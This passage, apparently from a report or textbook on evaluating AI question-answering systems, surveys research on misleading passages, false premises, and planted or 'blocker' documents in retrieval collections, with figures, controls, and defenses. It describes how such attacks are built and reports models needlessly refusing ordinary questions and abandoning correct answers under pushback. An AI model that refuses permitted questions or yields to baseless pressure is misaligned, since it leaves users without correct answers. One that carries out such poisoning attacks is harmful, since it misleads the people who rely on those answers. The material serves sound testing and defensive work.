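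The random descriptions did the most damage on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, where all six models became significantly less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 40.17% to 18.05%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 53.15% to 44.13%. On the other sets most models changed little, although Sonnet 3 dropped from 87.6% to 59.97% on TriviaQA. In all these runs, the operator's instructions told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The Claude models had generally varied more without that instruction.

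Many of these failures were abstentions. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the random description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them the model responded that it did not know something, and in 206 it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the person asking. One model refused to tell a self-described safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece's), replying that it could not help with illegal activities. Nobody had attacked the system, but the user was left without an answer, as a victim of an availability attack would be.

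The study also shows how far the worst case can fall below the average. Akpinar and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 11 kinds of description on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 31.5% with no description and averaged 27.6% across the 11 kinds. It scored only 14.5% with the worst kind, a person who believes things without checking them. With a kind that the researchers had designed to challenge the model, such as a conspiracy theorist, it scored 30.1%, close to its score with no description. An attacker who could write to a user's saved profile would do better to try all 11 kinds than to rely on the one that sounds most hostile.

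### Control runs

A control run repeats a test with everything the same except the attack. The tester then subtracts:

Effect of the attack = error rate under attack − error rate in the control runs

The simplest control is to ask the clean question again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Suppose a system answers 100 clean questions twice, and between the runs six right answers become wrong and six wrong ones become right. Under attack, 14 right answers become wrong and six wrong ones become right. Six of the 14 would probably have changed anyway, so the attack caused about eight.

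Even those eight could be due to chance. Akpinar and colleagues checked their results with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where two conditions disagree and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided. For 14 changes against six, that is about 12% of the time, too often to draw a firm conclusion. The same proportions in 1,000 questions would be very hard to explain by chance.

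The control also needs as many runs as the attack. Suppose a tester runs an attack 50 times per question and counts any wrong answer as a success. If the system has a 2% chance of a random error on each run, it will give at least one wrong answer in 50 runs about 64% of the time, even if the attack has no effect. If the tester compared those 50 runs with a single clean run, the attack would appear to succeed on most questions.

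When an attack adds text, comparing the result with the clean question isn't enough, because extra text may distract the model whatever it contains. The tester therefore also needs to run the question with harmless text of the same length in the same place. In the persona study, the descriptions that fitted the question partly serve this purpose, since Akpinar and colleagues asked for them to be similar in length to the random ones. Claude Sonnet 3 scored 47.59% on PubMedQA with a fitting description, higher than with no description, so the random descriptions did harm because of their content and not simply because they described the user.

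If the added text is false, the tester can also compare its effect with that of an accidental falsehood, such as an outdated figure or a typing error, to measure how much the attacker's skill adds. If a careless mistake misleads a system on 60% of questions and a carefully crafted document misleads it on 65%, the crafting accounts for only five percentage points. Most of the failures occur because the system accepts false text even when nobody crafted it to deceive.

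### False documents without an attacker

In *RAGSTRESS* (October 2026), Yang, Ma and Du ran a large test with harmless additions and plain falsehoods. They took multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and had a language model turn each one into a short reference article that stated the correct answer. The same model then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The full collection had 182,546 documents.

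Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers. One condition supplied no documents, one supplied only correct documents, and one drew on the whole mixed collection. Each of the other 12 used only one kind of damage at one severity. The system retrieved five documents per question, and the model received no instruction to distrust them.

Factual corruption is damage that makes the article give a wrong option as the answer. Contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a claim that a different one is right. "Relevance poisoning" also keeps the correct answer but adds two or three off-topic sentences, so it works as a control for contradiction. The fourth kind of damage, numeric typos, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 10 points. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three severities with damage.

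| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Off-topic sentences added | Contradiction added | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 65.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 31.7 | 27.2 |

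Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with correct ones and about 27% with factually corrupted ones. Because it followed its documents so closely, it gained more than the other models from correct ones but did worse with corrupted ones than with none. The 98.6% makes the model look better than it is, since the correct articles state the answer. All five models scored within 1.4 points of each other on correct documents, so it is hard to compare them on those alone.

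Subtracting the effect of the control, which added off-topic sentences, changes the result little for most of the models. Contradictions lowered Llama's accuracy by 66.9 points compared with correct documents, and off-topic sentences lowered it by 4.6, so the false content accounts for about 62 points. For Opus 4.6, it accounts for about 10. The control doesn't match the attack exactly, because the off-topic additions were two or three sentences long and the contradictions may have been shorter. Llama was also more sensitive to the control than the averages suggest. Its accuracy fell to 89.1% when the added sentences were furthest from the topic.

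A model's accuracy without documents didn't predict how well it resisted false ones. Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 without documents but scored 45 points lower when the articles named a wrong answer. Bolder falsehoods didn't always do more damage either. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with hedged contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with the boldest. However, the language model that wrote the contradictions also set their severity, and no human checked whether the levels seemed different.

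The single-damage conditions are severe because they leave the system no correct article to find. With the mixed collection, about 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged, yet accuracy ranged from 74.7% for Llama to 95.0% for Opus 4.6. The comparisons between kinds of damage are more useful than the absolute figures, which are a poor guide to any real collection. None of the five models is still current, including the newest, Opus 4.6.

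Yang and colleagues intended factual corruption to represent stale or mistyped content, such as a figure that nobody removed after a policy changed. But an attacker could plant the same article. If the hospital's collection contains last year's dose, the assistant receives the same words whether a clerk forgot to delete the page or somebody restored it on purpose. With the same settings, it is equally likely to give the wrong dose in both cases, so no test of the answers alone can distinguish the attack from the error.

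To tell whether a false page was planted or was an honest mistake, an operator can check the edit history, which may show who added the page and when. Accidental errors are likely to be spread through a collection, so several new pages that support the same false figure are suspicious, especially if somebody profits from it. The strongest sign of an attack may be that the page comes back under another title after a correction, which a merely outdated page wouldn't do. The distinction affects the repair, because deleting the page fixes an accidental error but doesn't stop an attacker from planting another.

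Plain falsehoods, written without testing them on the models, already brought Llama down to 27%, so more skillful wording could have lowered that by at most another 27 points. Against a model like this, an attacker mainly needs to get a false page into the collection and have the system retrieve it for the right question.

### Where official definitions draw the line

In the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design or implementation can make a system fail "outside the context of adversarial use". They give inaccuracy as an example but leave such flaws out of the taxonomy. It therefore covers the planted dose but not the stale one, even though the text is identical. This scope is reasonable for a catalog of attacks, but a hospital that tested only for the failures it covers would miss the clerk's mistake.

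The European Union's AI Act covers ordinary errors and attacks in separate paragraphs of one article. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against training-data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err.

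An outdated guideline falls under paragraph 4 of Article 15, and one planted by a hacker falls under paragraph 5. Other cases are less clear. An employee who falsifies a guideline they are allowed to edit is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. Someone who publishes a misleading web page on their own site is entitled to do so. Paragraph 5 doesn't mention the document collections that retrieval systems search, although a false document could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. Article 15 also requires the instructions for use to state a system's accuracy, but it doesn't specify accuracy under attack.

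Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it answers questions. The main stand-alone high-risk uses are in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk, so a hospital's dosing assistant might qualify.

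These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the date for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

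## Testing with misleading passages and hostile questions

The supplied passage and the question are the easiest inputs to test because a tester can alter them without touching a document collection or the web. Much of the method goes back to 2017, when Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. The systems they tested are long obsolete, but later researchers have kept reusing and adapting their attack.

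### How Jia and Liang built a misleading sentence

One of their passages mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a misleading sentence in four steps:

1. Software alters the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. Here 38 became 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
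2. The software picks a false answer of the right type from a fixed list of 26. If the true answer is a person, the false one is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Five paid workers each repair the statement, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The repairs are necessary because the third step can produce nonsense, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The finished Super Bowl sentence says that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. One system had correctly answered "John Elway", but answered "Jeff Dean" after this sentence was added to the end of the passage.

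AddSent tries every approved sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence. AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces them with other common words or words from the question to lower the system's expected score. The search can take thousands of queries, and the attacker has to see the probability the system gives to each possible answer. AddCommon works the same way but takes no words from the question.

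Jia and Liang scored the answers by F1. On a scale of 0 to 100, "Elway" alone would get partial credit of 67 and "Jeff Dean" would get 0. AddSent is the attack that lowered the average of all sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Four of the systems also faced the other attacks:

| Text added to the passage | Average F1 of four systems | F1 of human readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| One approved sentence at random (AddOneSent) | 43.4 | 89.2 |
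| The worst approved sentence (AddSent) | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| Ten common words found by search (AddCommon) | 46.1 | Not tested |
| Ten words found by search, some from the question (AddAny) | 6.7 | Not tested |

The human readers' loss of 3.4 points with a random sentence is a fairer measure than their 13-point loss on AddSent. AddSent uses the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so the readers had up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake. With a random sentence, the sixteen systems lost about 29 points on average, more than eight times as much as the readers.

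The wrong answers support this reading. When one of the four systems failed, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When human readers answered wrongly, their answer came from that sentence only 27.3% of the time.

A test item is unfair if the added sentence actually answers the question. Jia and Liang checked 100 successful attacks by hand and found one such case, in which the software had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Testers can usually spot an unfair item because human readers choose the added sentence too.

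Sentences chosen to fool one of the four systems also worked on the other three, which scored between 32 and 40. An attacker could therefore prepare a sentence on one system and use it against another. AddAny's word strings were less effective against other systems, most of which scored between 45 and 61.

### Changing the question instead of the passage

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested for overstability directly. They kept the passage the same and instead changed the question so that the original answer no longer held. One passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". BERT gave that answer to the original question with 98% probability. When the question asked what Robert Oppenheimer's new name was after the Spanish attack, BERT still answered "San Mateo", with 99% probability.

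An attack counted as a success only if the model became more confident in the old answer:

*P*(old answer | altered question) > *P*(old answer | original question)

BERT could have declined to answer, because it had trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with more than 43,000 questions that can't be answered from the passages. Even so, attacks that replaced names in the question succeeded on 54.7% of questions, and attacks that replaced other words with words of the same grammatical type succeeded on up to 95%. RoBERTa, which improved on BERT's training, failed on 34.5% of questions with replaced names.

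But many of the altered questions were faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and judged 84% of the name changes valid, but only 51% of the other word changes. The rest had broken grammar, made no sense ("Who built the monks?") or still had the same answer. Without the faulty questions, the success rates fall to roughly 46% for name changes and 48% for other word changes, so the apparent advantage of changing other words came almost entirely from faulty questions. Both figures are probably too low, since a question with one faulty alteration may also have a valid one. Testers can catch altered questions whose answer hasn't changed by giving them to people and seeing whether they return the old answer.

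### Pushing a system into giving no answer

A model that has learned to abstain can also abstain when it should answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three models on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and the same three on the original SQuAD, which has none. They then added sentences like Jia and Liang's to the test passages. The RoBERTa trained on the original SQuAD switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions. The one trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8%, but on a further 20.5% it switched to "unanswerable" although the answer was still in the passage.

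The second RoBERTa often ranked the right answer just below "unanswerable". When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the attack lowered its score by 16.4 points, compared with 21 for the first RoBERTa. Removing the option makes sense only in a test where every question has an answer, and an operator can rarely be sure of that.

Tran, Do and colleagues then designed an attack to make models abstain. They added a sentence that closely repeated the question but put "not" before its adjective. The three models that could abstain lost between 57 and 61 F1 points, and they switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of questions. The researchers suspect that these models find the sentence most like the question and decide from that sentence alone.

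This test is fair only if the right answer is still correct after the misleading text is added. A careless "not" in the added text can contradict the original sentence, and then abstaining may be the best response. If human readers also say the passage doesn't settle the question, that is a sign of this problem.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

All of these systems selected their answers from short passages. Chatbots now write their own answers, often after reading thousands of words, many of them irrelevant. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of invented words before questions from four standard tests and turned reasoning off where they could. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released successors to both models.

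Individual questions changed much more. For each question *i*, the researchers calculated

Δᵢ = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it

They then averaged the drop over the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Depending on the test, this "worst-tail degradation" was 4 to 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 7 to 26 for GPT-5.4. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on its worst tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its average fell by only three. Most models also did better on some questions, which hid many of the losses in the average.

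Invented words can't change the right answer, so these items are fair. But the worst tenth of any noisy results will show a drop, even if the added text has no effect. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, estimated how large a drop chance alone would produce, and subtracted that from the drop they observed.

Different models failed on different questions. On one test, the correlation between the models' changes averaged zero. An attacker using meaningless text, unlike one using Jia and Liang's sentences, would have to test the target system itself to find questions it fails on.

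Irrelevant text that sounds relevant is a harder test, and harder to build fairly. Suppose a question says that a clinic orders 40 boxes of gloves a week for six weeks and asks how many it receives. Adding that five of the boxes are blue doesn't change the answer, but adding that the supplier ran out and sent five fewer may change it. For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three extra clauses for each math problem. The researchers picked one that could plausibly distract but did not change the calculation, then checked a sample of the finished questions by hand. As a control, they wrote harmless filler containing the same numbers.

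*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) avoids most of this checking by building each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which and placing the distractors off the path to the answer. With either method, a tester should recheck any item on which several strong models give the same "wrong" number with plausible reasoning.

Newer models seem less affected by such distractors. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic questions. Accuracy fell, but less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort than for most of the other models.

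### False premises

A hostile question can also contain a false premise. Someone might ask why Peru moved its capital to Cusco. A system that explains the move repeats the error, since the capital is still Lima.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, asked widely used models questions with built-in premises about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false premises. The rate also varied with how strongly the question asserted its premise.

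A false premise seems to be more dangerous when it helps the model reach an answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared false premises that were equally coherent and equally unsupported. Models adopted only those that helped them reach an answer, and they were better at noticing missing information than false information. An invented figure that completes a dose calculation might therefore mislead a model more easily than an irrelevant one.

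Some developers have made clear progress. BullshitBench is a set of 100 nonsense questions in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, Anthropic's models began to reject more than 70% of them. Arena, a site that compares AI models, tested over 80 and concluded that developers can train models to reject nonsense, and that this ability doesn't simply come with size or reasoning. One of the three AI judges was an Anthropic model, but the other two came from OpenAI and Google.

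A test with only false-premise questions rewards a system that objects to everything. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found that methods which did better on false premises tended to do worse on normal questions, because their weak fact-checking rejected true premises too. Suppose a system challenges 90% of false premises and 10% of true ones. If half the test questions have false premises, 90% of its challenges are justified. If only 5% of users' questions have false premises, the share falls to about 32%.

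A fair test needs ordinary questions as well as ones with false premises, ideally in the proportion that users ask them. The tester also has to check every premise against a reliable source on the day of the test, since a false premise can become true. If a system searches the web, accepts the premise and cites good evidence for it, the premise is probably no longer false.

### Users who insist on a wrong answer

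An attacker can also dispute a right answer after the system gives it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and asserting something false changed between 15% and 34%. OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 18% of trials.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a much larger test on eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both now have newer versions. They replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. They needed this control because, on long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers even when nobody objected.

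Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions, where changing an answer clearly makes it better or worse. When a user claimed fairly confidently that the opposite was true, Haiku 4.5's chance of switching rose by 68 to 75 percentage points, and it was more likely to give up right answers than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also switched, but it was 51 points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Most of the objections made it redo the calculation, and when it showed its work it usually reached the right answer. A single "flip rate" would count both models' changes as the same failure.

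The wording of the objection matters too. On moral questions, ranking models by how much they yielded to a stated opinion had a correlation of about zero with ranking them by how much they yielded to a bare challenge. Opus 5 didn't change its position even on questions it found finely balanced. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that moving one instruction from the objection to the original question reversed the measured difference between two models.

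In a fair test, the objection must contain no evidence, because evidence could make changing the answer reasonable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model drops a right answer without new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user supplies evidence. The official answer can also be wrong. A tester should suspect this when several models abandon it for the same alternative and give sound reasoning.

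### Does more reasoning help?

More reasoning often helps, but not in every case. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of one test fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning removed much of the damage, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce the worst losses further. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning models were only 2% to 11% more accurate than others when faced with false premises.

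Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows why an average gain may not protect against an attacker. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, challenged their answers without giving a reason, and varied how much they could write before answering again. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

where *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens, the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop small enough to be chance. With 1,024 tokens, *a* was 0.66, *c* was 0.432 and *k* was 0.136, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. But an attacker challenges only right answers, and then *c* is irrelevant. For this model *k* had risen from 8.4% to 13.6%, so the longer replies helped honest users and the attacker alike.

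*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no supporting evidence or argument led models to abandon right answers but didn't help them correct wrong ones. The study looked at short factual answers. A model can redo a calculation, but thinking for longer may not help it produce a fact it never learned.

Extra reasoning can make models less accurate when a prompt contains distractors that look relevant. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) added misleading numbers or code to simple questions. On the questions with code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect without reasoning to around 80% with it, while o3 improved with more reasoning when there was only one distractor. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors that resembled the question made models reason for longer and answer less accurately. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reduced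 accuracy by up to 60% by placing text at the end of the prompt. Newer models may handle the same inputs better.

The reasoning models in *DAGGER* (2026) resisted distractors in math problems better than ordinary models, but their scores still fell by 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, may explain some of the disagreement. Attacks succeeded less often on average when the model was allowed more reasoning. But at almost every setting, they succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, and in those long cases the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. So a tester should use the reasoning setting that users will get and examine cases with unusually long reasoning separately.

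### Who is harmed when the asker is the attacker

Someone who knowingly tricks a chatbot into a wrong answer isn't deceived by it, so the harm starts when someone else relies on the answer. An attacker might publish a screenshot of a hospital's assistant approving a dangerous dose, without the messages that led to it. A customer might talk a company's chatbot into confirming a refund rule that doesn't exist and then demand the refund. If the system saves its answers to a shared record, the attacker's colleagues may later mistake the false answer for an ordinary one.

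An attacker can also get other people to submit the malicious input. A false premise in a widely shared question reaches everyone who pastes it into a chatbot, and a misleading passage reaches everyone who uploads the document containing it. These people are victims even though they submitted the input themselves.

Many people who ask questions with false premises simply believe those premises, so the wording of the reply matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false claims in five languages and found that models often buried their corrections in agreeable or indirect phrasing. The phrasing of a correction was related to how well it changed people's beliefs. A scorer who accepts any reply that contains a correction may therefore pass answers that leave the user misinformed.

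## Testing a system that answers from a document collection

A misleading passage that a user pastes into a chatbot always reaches the model, but a false document in a collection of millions reaches it only if the system retrieves that document for the right question. For the attack to succeed, the model must then change its answer after reading the document. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

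### Why one success rate isn't enough

If we ignore the rare cases where a system gives the attacker's answer by accident, the chance that a planted document works is

*P*(attacker's answer) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(attacker's answer | retrieved)

Suppose a tester plants 200 false documents in the hospital assistant's collection, one for each test question. The assistant retrieves 80 of them and gives the attacker's dose for 60 of those questions. The attack's success rate is 30% across all the questions, but 75% when the assistant retrieves the false document. If the hospital then installs a better search tool that finds 180 of the 200, the attack's success rate across all the questions could rise to about 68%, although neither the model nor the attack has changed.

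Zou and colleagues measured the two stages separately. Each of their planted texts had one part meant to get it retrieved and another containing the false claim, and they also tested each part alone. They planted five texts per question, and the system passed five texts to the model. In the table, "retrieved" is the share of planted texts that reached the model, and "success" is the share of questions that got the attacker's answer.

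| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 100% retrieved, 3% success | 100% retrieved, 6% success | 100% retrieved, 2% success |
| False claim only | 48% retrieved, 69% success | 99% retrieved, 100% success | 36% retrieved, 57% success |
| Both parts | 96% retrieved, 97% success | 100% retrieved, 99% success | 89% retrieved, 91% success |

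The operator needs to know which stage stopped an attack, because a change to the search software can undo protection that came from the search. Measuring only retrieval would make the texts in the first row look like a near-perfect attack, even though they changed almost no answers. The false claims did worse on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, but measuring only answers would not show that the search had missed most of them.

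### What PoisonedRAG assumed

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions in each of the three collections. Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO (8.8 million) is built from web pages that Microsoft's Bing collected. Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. The success rates of 91% to 99% are for PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available, but GPT-4 and six other models gave similar results. All eight models are long out of date.

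Five false texts are a tiny share of a collection of millions, but they made up nearly all of the five texts the model received in this experiment. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of those five were false. The attack succeeded on 44% to 54% of questions with one false text, 78% to 84% with three, and at least 99% with five. The headline rate therefore mostly measures how the model answers when all the texts it receives are false. The result with one false text is a better measure of how it weighs conflicting evidence.

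Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones, but how much this helps is unclear. When the system retrieved 50 texts per question, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. But in *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with 50 texts and a different language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and it succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions and on 67% and 64% of questions in the other two collections.

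The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* can add texts to the collection and knows the exact wording of each target question, but can't read the rest of the collection or query the language model. In one version the attacker can also inspect the search software, which made little difference to the results. An attacker could realistically add texts to a collection copied from Wikipedia. *PoisonedRAG* cites an estimate that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of its documents. For a hospital's internal guidelines, the attacker would more likely be an employee or someone using an employee's account.

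An attack can succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, the share of planted texts retrieved on Natural Questions fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%. *MIRAGE* drops the assumption that the attacker knows the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies how many words of the question the attacker knows. Two words make up a much larger share of a short question than of a long one, so a tester should report both the number of words the attacker knows and the share of the question they make up.

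Other researchers reduced the number of planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved, and proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs a single text. *ToxicRAG* also uses one per question. The argument about PoisonedRAG seems too strong. When Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG text per question in *Prevented is Not Protected*, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses on HotpotQA and 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Newer models may resist better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Yang and colleagues' test of accidental damage.

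Zou and colleagues' main tests also used a simple system that searched whole texts once and passed the top results to the model. Many working systems cut documents into smaller chunks and then use a reranker, a second model that compares each result with the question and reorders them. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps to a system running GPT-4o, and PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 13%. But a new attack designed for those steps succeeded on 92% of the questions, so the drop isn't good evidence of robustness. If an operator tests only with an older, published attack, it may fail just because it wasn't designed for that kind of system.

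### Thirteen attacks on fifteen collections

These studies are hard to compare because each used its own questions, models and settings. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks under the same conditions. Seven try to produce a chosen wrong answer, three try to make the system refuse a particular question, and three try to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. The researchers used 100 questions for each goal, usually used GPT-4o-mini as the language model, and retrieved five texts per question.

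The researchers started with five standard collections and made two larger versions of each by adding more texts that contain the correct answers. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Attack and collection | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO | 81 | 30 | 8 |
| CorruptRAG (stronger version), Natural Questions | 88 | 50 | 20 |
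| CorruptRAG (stronger version), MS MARCO | 96 | 66 | 44 |

In the original Natural Questions collection, the search usually finds only one correct text per question, so the planted texts have little competition. The additions push many of the planted texts out of the top five results. The retrieval score for PoisonedRAG's texts fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. This score combines the share of planted texts found with the share of results that are planted.

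Retrieval explains only part of the drop. In the largest version, the model still read about one planted text per question on average, yet the attack succeeded on 3% of questions, compared with 48% in Zou and colleagues' test with one planted text among five. The two tests used different language models, but the other retrieved texts also differed. Most of the other four texts in the standard collection don't answer the question at all, while several in the expanded collection state the correct answer.

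A success rate measured on one collection can therefore be a very poor guide to the rate on another. Results differed even among the original five collections. BadRAG, one of the trigger attacks, succeeded on 35% of the questions from Natural Questions and none of those from SQuAD. PoisonedRAG's 62% on Natural Questions is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same collection. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the change of language model.

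They also tested seven defenses, and the results varied widely. On Natural Questions, two filters that look for odd text left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 60% and 61%. TrustRAG, which removes suspicious documents and then checks the rest against the model's own knowledge, cut the success rate to 5% and raised accuracy from 27% to 68%. Two defenses that change how the model uses its documents almost eliminated the refusal attacks, but PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 57% and 58% of questions.

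The easiest step for an operator is to count the correct documents that the search finds for each important question. A hospital may have a drug's dose in only one guideline, which makes its collection more like the original Natural Questions than the expanded versions. Copying the guideline five times might help in a test like this one, but then someone has to update every copy when the dose changes.

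### Documents that stop the system from answering

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied "blocker" documents, which make a system decline to answer one particular question. The system might say that it lacks information, or that answering would be unsafe. The attacker adds one document to the collection, and can repeatedly edit it and query the system to see how it responds. The attacker needs to know the question, but not which language model or search software the system uses.

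The systems retrieved the blockers for more than 97% of the target questions. The blockers stopped between 28% and 73% of the answers, depending on the collection, the search software and the model. The six models in the main test were small and are now obsolete. In a trial on ten questions, blockers built for GPT-4o worked once, and those built for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash worked three times each. Blockers built for one small model worked on another at most 19% of the time, so an attacker would usually need access to the target system or a good copy of it.

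A test that counts only wrong answers will miss this attack and may record an improvement. Suppose the hospital assistant answers 92 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines three. After someone plants blockers, it answers 50 correctly, gets three wrong and declines 47. The attacker's dose never appears and wrong answers fall, but the assistant is far less useful. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, perhaps because the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to answer.

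The researchers counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before the attack, rightly or wrongly, but not afterward. They excluded questions the system had declined before the attack. Recognizing a refusal was harder than they expected. In one case, the system wrote a long, apologetic reply about a television series without giving the number of seasons. An automatic similarity measure rated this reply much closer to the original answer (0.78) than to a standard refusal (0.34). They therefore used another language model to judge whether each reply answered the question, and also searched for the phrase "I don't know".

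How often blockers succeed also depends on the collection. Zhang and colleagues' three blocker attacks succeeded on 59% to 87% of questions with the original Natural Questions, but on no more than 5% with its medium expansion.

### When the false text is in the training data

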